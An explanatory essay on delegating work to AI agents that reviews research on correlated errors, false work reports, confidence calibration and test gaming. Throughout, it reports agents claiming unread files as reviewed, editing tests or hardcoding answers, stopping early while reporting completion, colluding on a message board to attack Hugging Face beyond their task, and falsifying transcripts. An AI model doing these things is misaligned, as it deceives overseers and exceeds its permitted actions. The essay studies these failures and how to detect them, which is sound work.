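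Spiro, citing an earlier study of crowds, puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If that is right, the errors of the three commercial models are several times more correlated than people's. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who always give probabilities close to 50% will both be about 0.5 too high when the answer is "no" and 0.5 too low when it is "yes". Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they share no blind spots. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same method of calculating the correlation for both people and models.

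The models may also have learned some biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the probability of "yes" on technology questions by an average of 25 percentage points, the same as the models. Human and model biases followed a similar pattern across five subject areas. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but if models learned these biases from people, a human reviewer could miss some of the same errors as the AI agent.

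None of these studies measured error correlation for both people and copies on the same work. On short questions, copies of one model probably fail together more than people with different backgrounds would. The evidence doesn't show how large the difference is, or what it would be if the people were clerks who had all trained under the same manager.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two delegates can fail on the same items just because those items are hard. Suppose two clerks work independently. Half the invoices are easy, and each clerk gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and each clerk gets 50% of them right. Overall, each clerk gets 70% right. Someone who knew only that figure would expect the clerks to be both right or both wrong on 58% of invoices, but they will be on 66%. The extra eight percentage points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard invoices.

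In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) use this point to challenge claims that language models agree too much. Garg also worked on the study of 350 models. When the three reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

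That could mean the models have few blind spots in common. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they couldn't distinguish a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot from one that is simply hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated. As they added other developers' models, the difficulty estimates changed and correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. Jo and colleagues conclude that shared failure is hardest to measure where it is most common. They add that using people as the baseline would still require choosing which people.

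If all ten copies misread a notice, the manager with ten branches faces the same damage whether the notice was hard for everyone or only for that model. But the cause affects which remedy she should choose. A clerk can help if only the model is likely to misread the notice, but a clerk may also misread a badly written one, so head office should rewrite it.

A different objection is that many AI failures are random. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is random. They generally ran each question or task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Variance as a share of total error ranges from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when all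 its errors are inconsistent.

The random share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, both on science questions and on a benchmark in which agents repair real software. Within a single task, a model's longer attempts also varied more than its shorter ones, even though both succeeded about equally often. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

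The correlations in the table apply only to a limited extent to delegated work, because they all come from short answers, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the extended reasoning that some of their models offer. An agent that reconciles a month of accounts may take hundreds of steps, and two copies could go wrong at different ones. Their correlation might then be well below 0.9, which would make a second attempt more useful than the short-answer studies suggest. But not all error is random, and a long task can still contain a step that every copy gets wrong, such as reading the American date.

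### What happened when copies could communicate

In all but one of these measurements, the copies worked separately, so the correlation came from a common cause. An incident in July 2026 shows how contagion and coordination can add to the correlation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

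METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with such tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

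Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. They didn't submit them because they believed that the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any answer that came from cheating. They got this belief from the published paper about the test, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents that read the same paper could separately reach the same false conclusion, in which case the paper would be a common cause of their errors. The belief then also spread between agents through the board. About ten hours after the board opened, its founder passed the belief to a newly arrived agent with the same task, and the newcomer organised much of the later work around it.

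That newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents divided up their assignments and passed parts on. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest of the group.

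The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some may have joined only briefly. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They justified taking part by saying that the information was valuable to the group and that they wanted to help their "peers".

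Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The cases it saw were all small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones.

Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did had often gone looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that almost every copy would have joined the attack. METR's counts are approximate because it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material.

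We also don't know how much the shared weights contributed. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5%, so agents did not need identical weights to work together. Nobody has repeated the test with a more varied group of models, or with people. A group of human hackers might well have shared a false rumour and divided up the work too, but an employee who wants accomplices normally has to approach colleagues one at a time. By contrast, hundreds of agents switched to the attack on 11 July within hours of reading that another agent had found a way in.

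## Do AI agents tell you when they have failed?

A manager who can't watch the work depends on the worker's report. When a clerk says that the month's invoices are reconciled, the manager needs to know how many she actually checked and how sure she is about the doubtful ones. A false report can be worse than none, because it gives the manager a reason to stop looking for errors.

AI agents often report work that their own transcripts show they did not do. Researchers call this overclaiming. Agents overclaim even though they seem able to report accurately, since on a short job the record of every file they opened is still in their context window.

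### Reviews that leave files unopened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs for measuring overclaiming. In one, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. In another, it turns 519 documents about a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The other three are a security audit of a billing service, a review of the settings that control a company's servers, and a decision on whether a payments program is ready for release.

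Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and the files for each job fit into the context window of every commercial model in the test. The instructions didn't encourage lying, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

A program searched the results of each agent's tool calls to establish which files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the results included at least one line found only in that file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a complete review. When Opus 4.8 classified each incomplete run eight times, all eight classifications agreed in 91% of cases.

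| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report misled the reader by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 program files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample".

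A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 program files. This was true, but the report left out that the model had never opened 85 of them.

The models misled readers in different ways. When Opus 5 left files unopened, it always described its coverage, but 59% of the time it falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it did not mention the unopened files. A manager who checked only for false statements would think Grok much more honest than Opus, although Grok's reports on incomplete work were misleading more often (76% versus 59%).

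Some reports were specific enough for a manager to act on. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one folder. A manager could give those 113 to someone else.

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but they had warned their readers. These rates combine jobs in which some defects were harder to find than others, so reading may not explain the whole difference. Reading clearly mattered, though, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

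Getting agents to read more improved their reviews but did not make them more honest about the incomplete ones. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to divide the job among other agents or prohibited it from doing so. Requiring this raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

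An agent may open a file without checking its contents. When researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, the model restated the faulty step correctly in the reports that approved the proof, without mentioning the change. In those reports it also described every step as justified, although the faulty step had no justification. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from training instead of checking the proof it was given.

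OverclaimBench doesn't measure how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also didn't test people. An employee who had to summarise 519 documents by the end of the day might also skip some, and we don't know whether she would admit it in her report.

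### Reports from real software projects

Conversations between software developers and their agents give a better idea of ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 agent reports from a collection of such conversations and compared each with the transcript up to that point. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the transcript contradicted or did not support, and most of the 162 contained more than one. Results that Yang and colleagues give elsewhere imply that about a fifth of the individual claims they could settle were unfaithful.

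This definition is broader than overclaiming because it also covers errors such as a wrong explanation of a fault. Yang and colleagues sorted by type 339 other claims that the agent admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add to more than 100%.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
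| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the files showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for a loss of sound, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as running and healthy, but the health check applied to the old one |

In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it had delivered the changes to a different branch from the one the developer was using. Similarly, an agent at the invoice desk might pay the right amount into a supplier's old bank account, receive a genuine payment confirmation, and report the invoice as settled.

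Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, as a few much longer cases raised the average.

Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from an earlier, larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. For that study, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, the agent misreported the state of its own work. Objections of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. This growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools, so part of it may reflect developers moving from one to the other.

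Tang and colleagues could see how an episode ended in only 9.33% of cases. Of those, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and 2.99% with the agent correcting itself. The 2.99% figure probably makes agents look worse than they are, because they counted a problem only if a developer objected, so an agent that caught its own mistake first would usually not appear in the data. The method also misses false reports that nobody noticed.

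Both studies rely on developers who chose to publish their conversations, mostly early adopters working on public projects. Rates elsewhere can be very different. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents declared success on tasks they had failed in two benchmarks. The rate was 3% in simulated telephone-company support and 45–48% in other customer-service work. Among coding agents that assessed their own work and gave an explicit status, it was 75.8%.

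### How much is an agent's confidence worth?

When an agent doesn't report a failure, its level of confidence may not reveal the failure either. As we saw earlier, even a well-calibrated agent's confidence often doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and further tests suggest that confidence is least reliable on the jobs where a manager most needs it.

On long tasks, agents are far too confident. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through a task, agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, they had picked up some sign of trouble and their confidence had fallen to 65%, but a manager who relied on that figure would still expect about twice as many successes as she got.

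Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If a manager sends a clerk only the invoices on which an agent reports low confidence, the clerk may therefore check too many easy invoices and too few hard ones.

Confidence figures from different models are also hard to compare. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could recognise a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, or was higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the figure depended mainly on which model had answered. This was one unusual task, and the result may not apply to office work.

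Results are more favourable on short factual questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Two models scored better than the human tester, though a single person is a weak baseline. Several others scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence accurately.

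Asking agents in advance whether they will succeed doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chances of success before they started coding tasks. Newer Claude models made better estimates than older ones, and several models lowered theirs with experience, but all remained overconfident to some degree.

A manager may see only that an agent has marked a task as complete. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from a page's text marked 99–100% of these tasks as complete, but they had failed 54–85% of the tasks they marked. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 marked only about 65% as complete, but they had also failed more than half of those.

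### Do people report their work more accurately?

People also record work they haven't done. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency doctors' notes with what the doctors did. Observers shadowed nine trainee doctors through 180 patient visits, made sound recordings and ticked off each examination as it happened. The doctors knew they were being observed but thought the study was about how they used their time.

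The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the doctors' claims to have asked about symptoms in a particular part of the body. The figure is low partly because many notes included a standard sentence saying that all other symptoms were absent, which the researchers counted as a claim about every remaining part. Without that sentence, the figure was 54.2%. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the claims about physical examinations that they could check.

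These doctors may have been unusually inaccurate, because American payment rules rewarded longer notes and the software could fill in standard text automatically. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* describes two studies of a range of services. When a typical action had not taken place, doctors' records correctly left it out 90% of the time in one study and 97% in the other. For individual actions in one of those studies, the figure was as low as 9%. Doctors also failed to record work they had done. In another study, their notes mentioned only 31% of the times they had advised a patient about smoking.

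The evidence does not show that AI agents make false reports more often than people do. About a fifth of the claims in the agents' coding reports were unfaithful, and observers could not confirm roughly half of the examinations recorded in the doctors' notes. The jobs are too different for a fair comparison, and nobody has given people and agents the same long review and checked both sets of reports.

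AI agents and human employees differ more clearly in which of their statements are false. Among patients with abdominal or related complaints, observers couldn't confirm 3 of the 55 abdominal or genitourinary examinations the doctors recorded, compared with 27 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations recorded for the same patients. The doctors mostly invented the examinations that were least likely to matter, although observers also couldn't confirm 4 of the 38 heart and lung examinations recorded for patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

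An agent that hasn't opened a file has much less basis for judging whether the file matters. In a review of server settings, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read all 100 files but had skipped 22, including the one with the only planted defect. A manager used to employees cutting corners on trivial items may wrongly assume that what an agent skips is trivial too.

Employees and agents also misreport their work for different reasons. A doctor may pad a note to get paid, and a clerk may hide a mistake because she fears a reprimand. Managers can respond by changing the payment rule or the way they treat people who own up. An agent has no wages or job to protect in the ordinary sense. It more likely misreports because its training rewarded the appearance of finished work, and if so, promising not to punish it may change little.

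People may also show signs that their reports are false. A clerk who claims to have checked 240 delivery notes might hesitate when her manager asks about one of them, or she might have left the office at three. None of these studies measured how well managers notice such signs, and a doctor's written note doesn't contain them either. But a false report from an agent can be full of the details that managers take as evidence of care. In the security audit, Fable 5 described reading about 2,300 lines across 100 files and listed the parts of the program they belonged to, but it had opened 41 of the files. False reports can also mislead language models that act as judges. Advani found that on customer-service tasks these models seemed to rely on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

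### Checking a report against the transcript

An agent's transcript records much of what a clerk could do unseen, which gives the agent's manager one advantage over an employer of people. If an agent claims "I read all 240 files", a simple program can compare that claim with the list of files the agent opened.

Other claims take more judgement. Yang and colleagues developed a tool called FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

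1. It takes a finished report and the transcript of the work that came before it.
2. It picks out the claims in the report that the transcript could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the relevant actions and results, using the kinds of error found in the disputed claims as a guide.
4. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes the evidence.

Yang and colleagues compared it with the same model asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Both versions checked 2,356 claims that the researchers had already labelled. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

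| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines the share of unfaithful claims a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for faithful claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the page relied on a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, but the simple request did not.

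This makes a manager's job much easier, but FaithDetector still missed 63 unfaithful claims, about one in eight. The researchers built the tool and also labelled the claims themselves, and they acknowledge that the tool and the labels may share errors. They tested the tool only on public projects and don't yet know whether its warnings help people make better decisions.

Simple, inexpensive text classifiers can help people decide which reports to read first. Advani trained such classifiers to recognise false claims of success. For the same amount of human reviewing, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge.

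A transcript can show that an agent received a file, but not that it checked the file properly, as happened with the faulty proof. It may also contain false information from outside. In one of the altered web tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked to return an item to Amazon, received a fake confirmation that the researchers had arranged, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Its report matched its transcript, but there had been no return. The manager at the invoice desk would therefore need to check the bank statement as well as the transcript.

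The manager also needs to know that the transcript is genuine. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. The program that records the transcript should therefore store it where the agent can't change it.

Better reports would make this checking quicker. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent name the exact version of the work it is reporting on, give the conditions under which it was tested, point to the evidence, and list what it hasn't checked. For example, one agent assured a user that a plug-in would start normally, but it had tested the plug-in only with a stand-in for the real program. An accurate report would have described that test and said that nobody had yet tried the plug-in with the real program. An invoice agent could likewise report that it had matched 180 invoices to purchase orders, link to each match, and say that it hadn't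 opened the delivery notes.

### Training agents to admit failure

Developers have tried to train models to be more candid. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI found that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

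Training models not to deceive seems to have helped in some situations. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on tasks they could not complete as instructed, for example because a file would not download. Some agents wrote their own file and presented it as the real one. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained not to deceive, also often wrote a substitute but consistently labelled it as synthetic. On another task, however, GPT-5 deceived the user in 62.5% of runs, compared with 27.5% for the older GPT-4.1.

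OpenAI released the later GPT-5.6 models after it had started rewarding models for admitting failure, but on OverclaimBench their reports still misled the reader in 93.6% of incomplete runs. Impossible tasks and unfinished tasks test different kinds of admission, though, and a model may learn to say that a file is missing without learning to say that it skipped 85 files it could have opened.

OpenAI has also worked on "confessions", training that directly rewards a model for reporting its own failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that such rewards can be effective. The paper's own experiments show that models can be unpredictable about admitting errors when training doesn't reward them for it.

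Feng and colleagues took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it further on an arithmetic puzzle, in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. They repeated this training 20 times, and the resulting models had similar success rates, between 34% and 49%. But one of them admitted only 26% of its failures, while another admitted 90%.

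Very small differences were enough to cause this. In one experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which slightly altered the rounding, and the rate of admission ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point with different random choices, and the rate ranged from 11% to 88%.

Penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour on puzzles it got wrong can make the results more consistent. This roughly halved the variation between small models, though they also solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and puzzle-solving improved slightly. Directly rewarding admissions of failure can also work, but only if the model still makes some, because otherwise the training has nothing to reinforce.

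These were small models doing puzzles, and limited tests of two other model families did not show the same large variation. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training. But if the result holds for larger agents, a new version could process invoices as well as the last one and be much less likely to report its failures. A company would have to test how well the agent does the work and how reliably it reports failure separately each time the supplier updated the model.

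## Do AI agents shirk, or do they satisfy the letter of the instruction?

When a clerk leaves delivery notes unopened, her manager may suspect her of shirking. An AI agent can also leave them unopened, and some users now call their agents lazy. Whether they are right matters because the usual remedies for shirking, closer supervision and better incentives, assume that the delegate would rather avoid effort.

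### Effort on the job and scores in training

Economists usually describe an employee as choosing the level of effort, *e*, that maximises

w(m(e)) − c(e)

Here m is what the principal measures, w is the pay that depends on m, and c is the burden of the effort on the employee, in time, boredom or tiredness. She adds effort as long as the extra pay outweighs the extra burden. If some part of her work doesn't affect m, effort on that part earns her nothing, and she does only as much of it as she doesn't mind doing.

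Suppose the clerk would pay 50 cents to avoid opening a delivery note, and the manager deducts $50 for every unopened note an audit finds. If the audit covers 2% of invoices, skipping a note costs her $1 on average, so she opens it. If the manager cuts the audit to 0.5%, skipping costs only 25 cents, so she stops opening notes once she learns of the change and starts again when the audit returns to 2%.

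With an AI agent, the training algorithm does the maximising. It raises the average value of

G(attempt) − λL(attempt)

G is the grader's score, L is the length of the attempt or the computing power it uses, and λ sets the penalty for length. If the developer doesn't penalise length, λ is zero.

Suppose the grader notices an unopened delivery note in a share q of training attempts and takes off s points each time. Opening the note makes the attempt one unit longer.

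1. If qs is greater than λ, attempts that open the note score higher on average, so training reinforces opening it.
2. If qs is less than λ, training reinforces skipping it.
3. If q and λ are both zero, this training pushes neither way, and the agent's behaviour depends on what it learned elsewhere.

None of these conditions involves the manager's audit, and raising the audit rate from 0.5% to 2% doesn't change the agent's weights. We should therefore expect a clerk to put in less effort where no one is checking now, and an agent's work to fall short where graders couldn't check during training. Without a length penalty, training doesn't reward the agent for saving effort, and the agent may even do unnecessary work if extra work sometimes raised its score.

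Agents can also react to signs that someone will check their work, so this contrast isn't absolute. In the ExploitGym incident, agents held back answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts. An agent might open more delivery notes if its instructions mention an audit. Whether penalties and rewards offered on the job have much effect is a separate question.

### How people game measures

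Both models predict trouble wherever the measure misses part of the job. Steven Kerr collected human examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one, an insurance company judged its claims staff partly by complaints from policyholders and partly by how many claims they paid within two days. Policyholders seldom complained about overpayments, though they did about underpayments, and asking a doctor to clarify a bill took time. New employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The rule cost the company money, but the employees who followed it weren't necessarily lazy, because they were doing what the company rewarded.

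Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that if a job has several parts that compete for the employee's time, and the principal can measure only some of them, a bigger bonus for the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. Paying a clerk for each invoice she clears may therefore lead her to leave more delivery notes unopened. A fixed salary may work better, but only if she is willing to do some checking without a bonus.

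People sometimes tamper with the measure itself. To find Chicago teachers who had altered their pupils' answers on standardised tests, *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely runs of identical answers. It estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and the cheating seemed to respond strongly to small changes in incentives. Altering answer sheets is extra work, so these teachers were gaming the measure without shirking.

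### Agents that pass the test without doing the job

AI agents also tamper with measures. METR (2026) observed this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task prohibits. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests.

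The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so an estimate of nearly seven working weeks is far longer than any task in the test. Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't help much either, because it leaves no attempts at several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

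One way to count cheating more reliably is to set tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests in two sets of coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might imply that the right answer is 2, while the test accepts only 3. They instructed the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

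GPT-5, now more than a year old, passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or created objects that counted as equal to anything. Editing the tests broke an explicit instruction, so these agents met the scoring criterion rather than the letter of their instructions.

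Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. On the software projects with contradictory tests, the rate fell from 54% to 9% when GPT-5 could flag a task for a person and stop. GPT-5 therefore seems to have cheated partly because it had no other accepted way to finish. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. In *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt included an instruction not to cheat. The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it.

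Few managers set impossible tasks on purpose, but agents can also pass the tests for achievable tasks without doing the whole job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 30 programs, from a small data reader to a complete operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. An equivalent failure at the invoice desk would be a payment system that handles discounts, credit notes and partial deliveries separately but fails on an invoice with all three.

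Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs did far worse on the hidden ones. In the more severe cases (the 90th percentile), the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming, which seems too strong. An agent may build every feature as specified and still lack the skill to make them work together, and weaker models did have larger gaps. But one agent's supposed compiler, a program that should translate code for a computer to run, was 2,900 lines that stored the answers to the visible tests. Lack of skill might explain why the agent didn't write a real compiler, but a desire to save effort is a poor explanation for writing 2,900 lines.

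In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) observed agents working hard to find existing solutions instead of solving problems themselves. On difficult tasks from three large software projects, nearly every model looked for the official solution, typically after its own attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history first, then the raw storage behind it, and then the rest of the computer. Gui had removed the solution beforehand and cut off the internet, so none of these searches could succeed. A few of them, such as listing installed software, could have had an ordinary purpose.

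Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where someone had left the answer accessible. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but its results fit the training model well. A clerk who knows the answers are gone has no reason to keep searching for them, but an agent may keep searching because that once earned a high score.

### Agents that stop early

Agents appear to game their tests, and users' complaints suggest that they also avoid work. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that on large, loosely specified jobs, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left something undone but reported that it had finished. It was most likely to skip the trickier parts, especially when it wasn't obvious whether they were complete.

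In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that a user could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility.

Telling the agent to be thorough often didn't help. It made excuses for stopping, such as time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt then required the agent to state that it had gone through an entire checklist before it could finish, but it sometimes said this when it hadn't.

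Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a similar case that Fortune heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 but had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but it is easy to believe because agents also skipped files in OverclaimBench.

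Experiments have also found agents stopping early. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, gave five models jobs in seven simulated business settings, including finance and logistics, and allowed them more tool calls than each job required. In some failed runs, the agent submitted its work as final with less than a quarter of the goals completed and over half its tool calls unused. These made up 2.4% of the failed runs that ended in a final submission on the smallest jobs, and 54.0% on jobs about sixteen times as large.

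In one of the large jobs, GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages of documents. It submitted its work after 11 pages, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When the program prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without doing more work.

Not all agents behave like this. Grok 4.6 completed all 256 bookings in one of the largest logistics jobs, which involved 3,571 tool calls and 170 errors. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), an older test in which agents built whole programs from a description, Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished too soon on 49.0% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-5 had the opposite problem on 84.5% of tasks, where it never declared the work finished.

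When agents repair software, they often keep working long after they have solved the problem. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful runs, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct repair, depending on the setting. The agents used about half or more of these later steps to check their work. Some checking made sense because they couldn't be sure the repair was right, but an employee trying to avoid effort would hardly do so much. In some runs, the agent kept going until it had broken a correct repair.

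### Why agents leave work undone

Several causes could make an agent look lazy, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Work most likely to be missing | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders fooled by appearances | Parts whose absence is hard to notice | Better grading in training |
| A penalty for length or computing power | Any work that added less to the score than its length cost | A smaller penalty in training |
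| Product settings | Work of many kinds, starting when a setting changed | A different setting |
| Inability | Parts the agent cannot do or doesn't know how to begin | A better model, tools or instructions |

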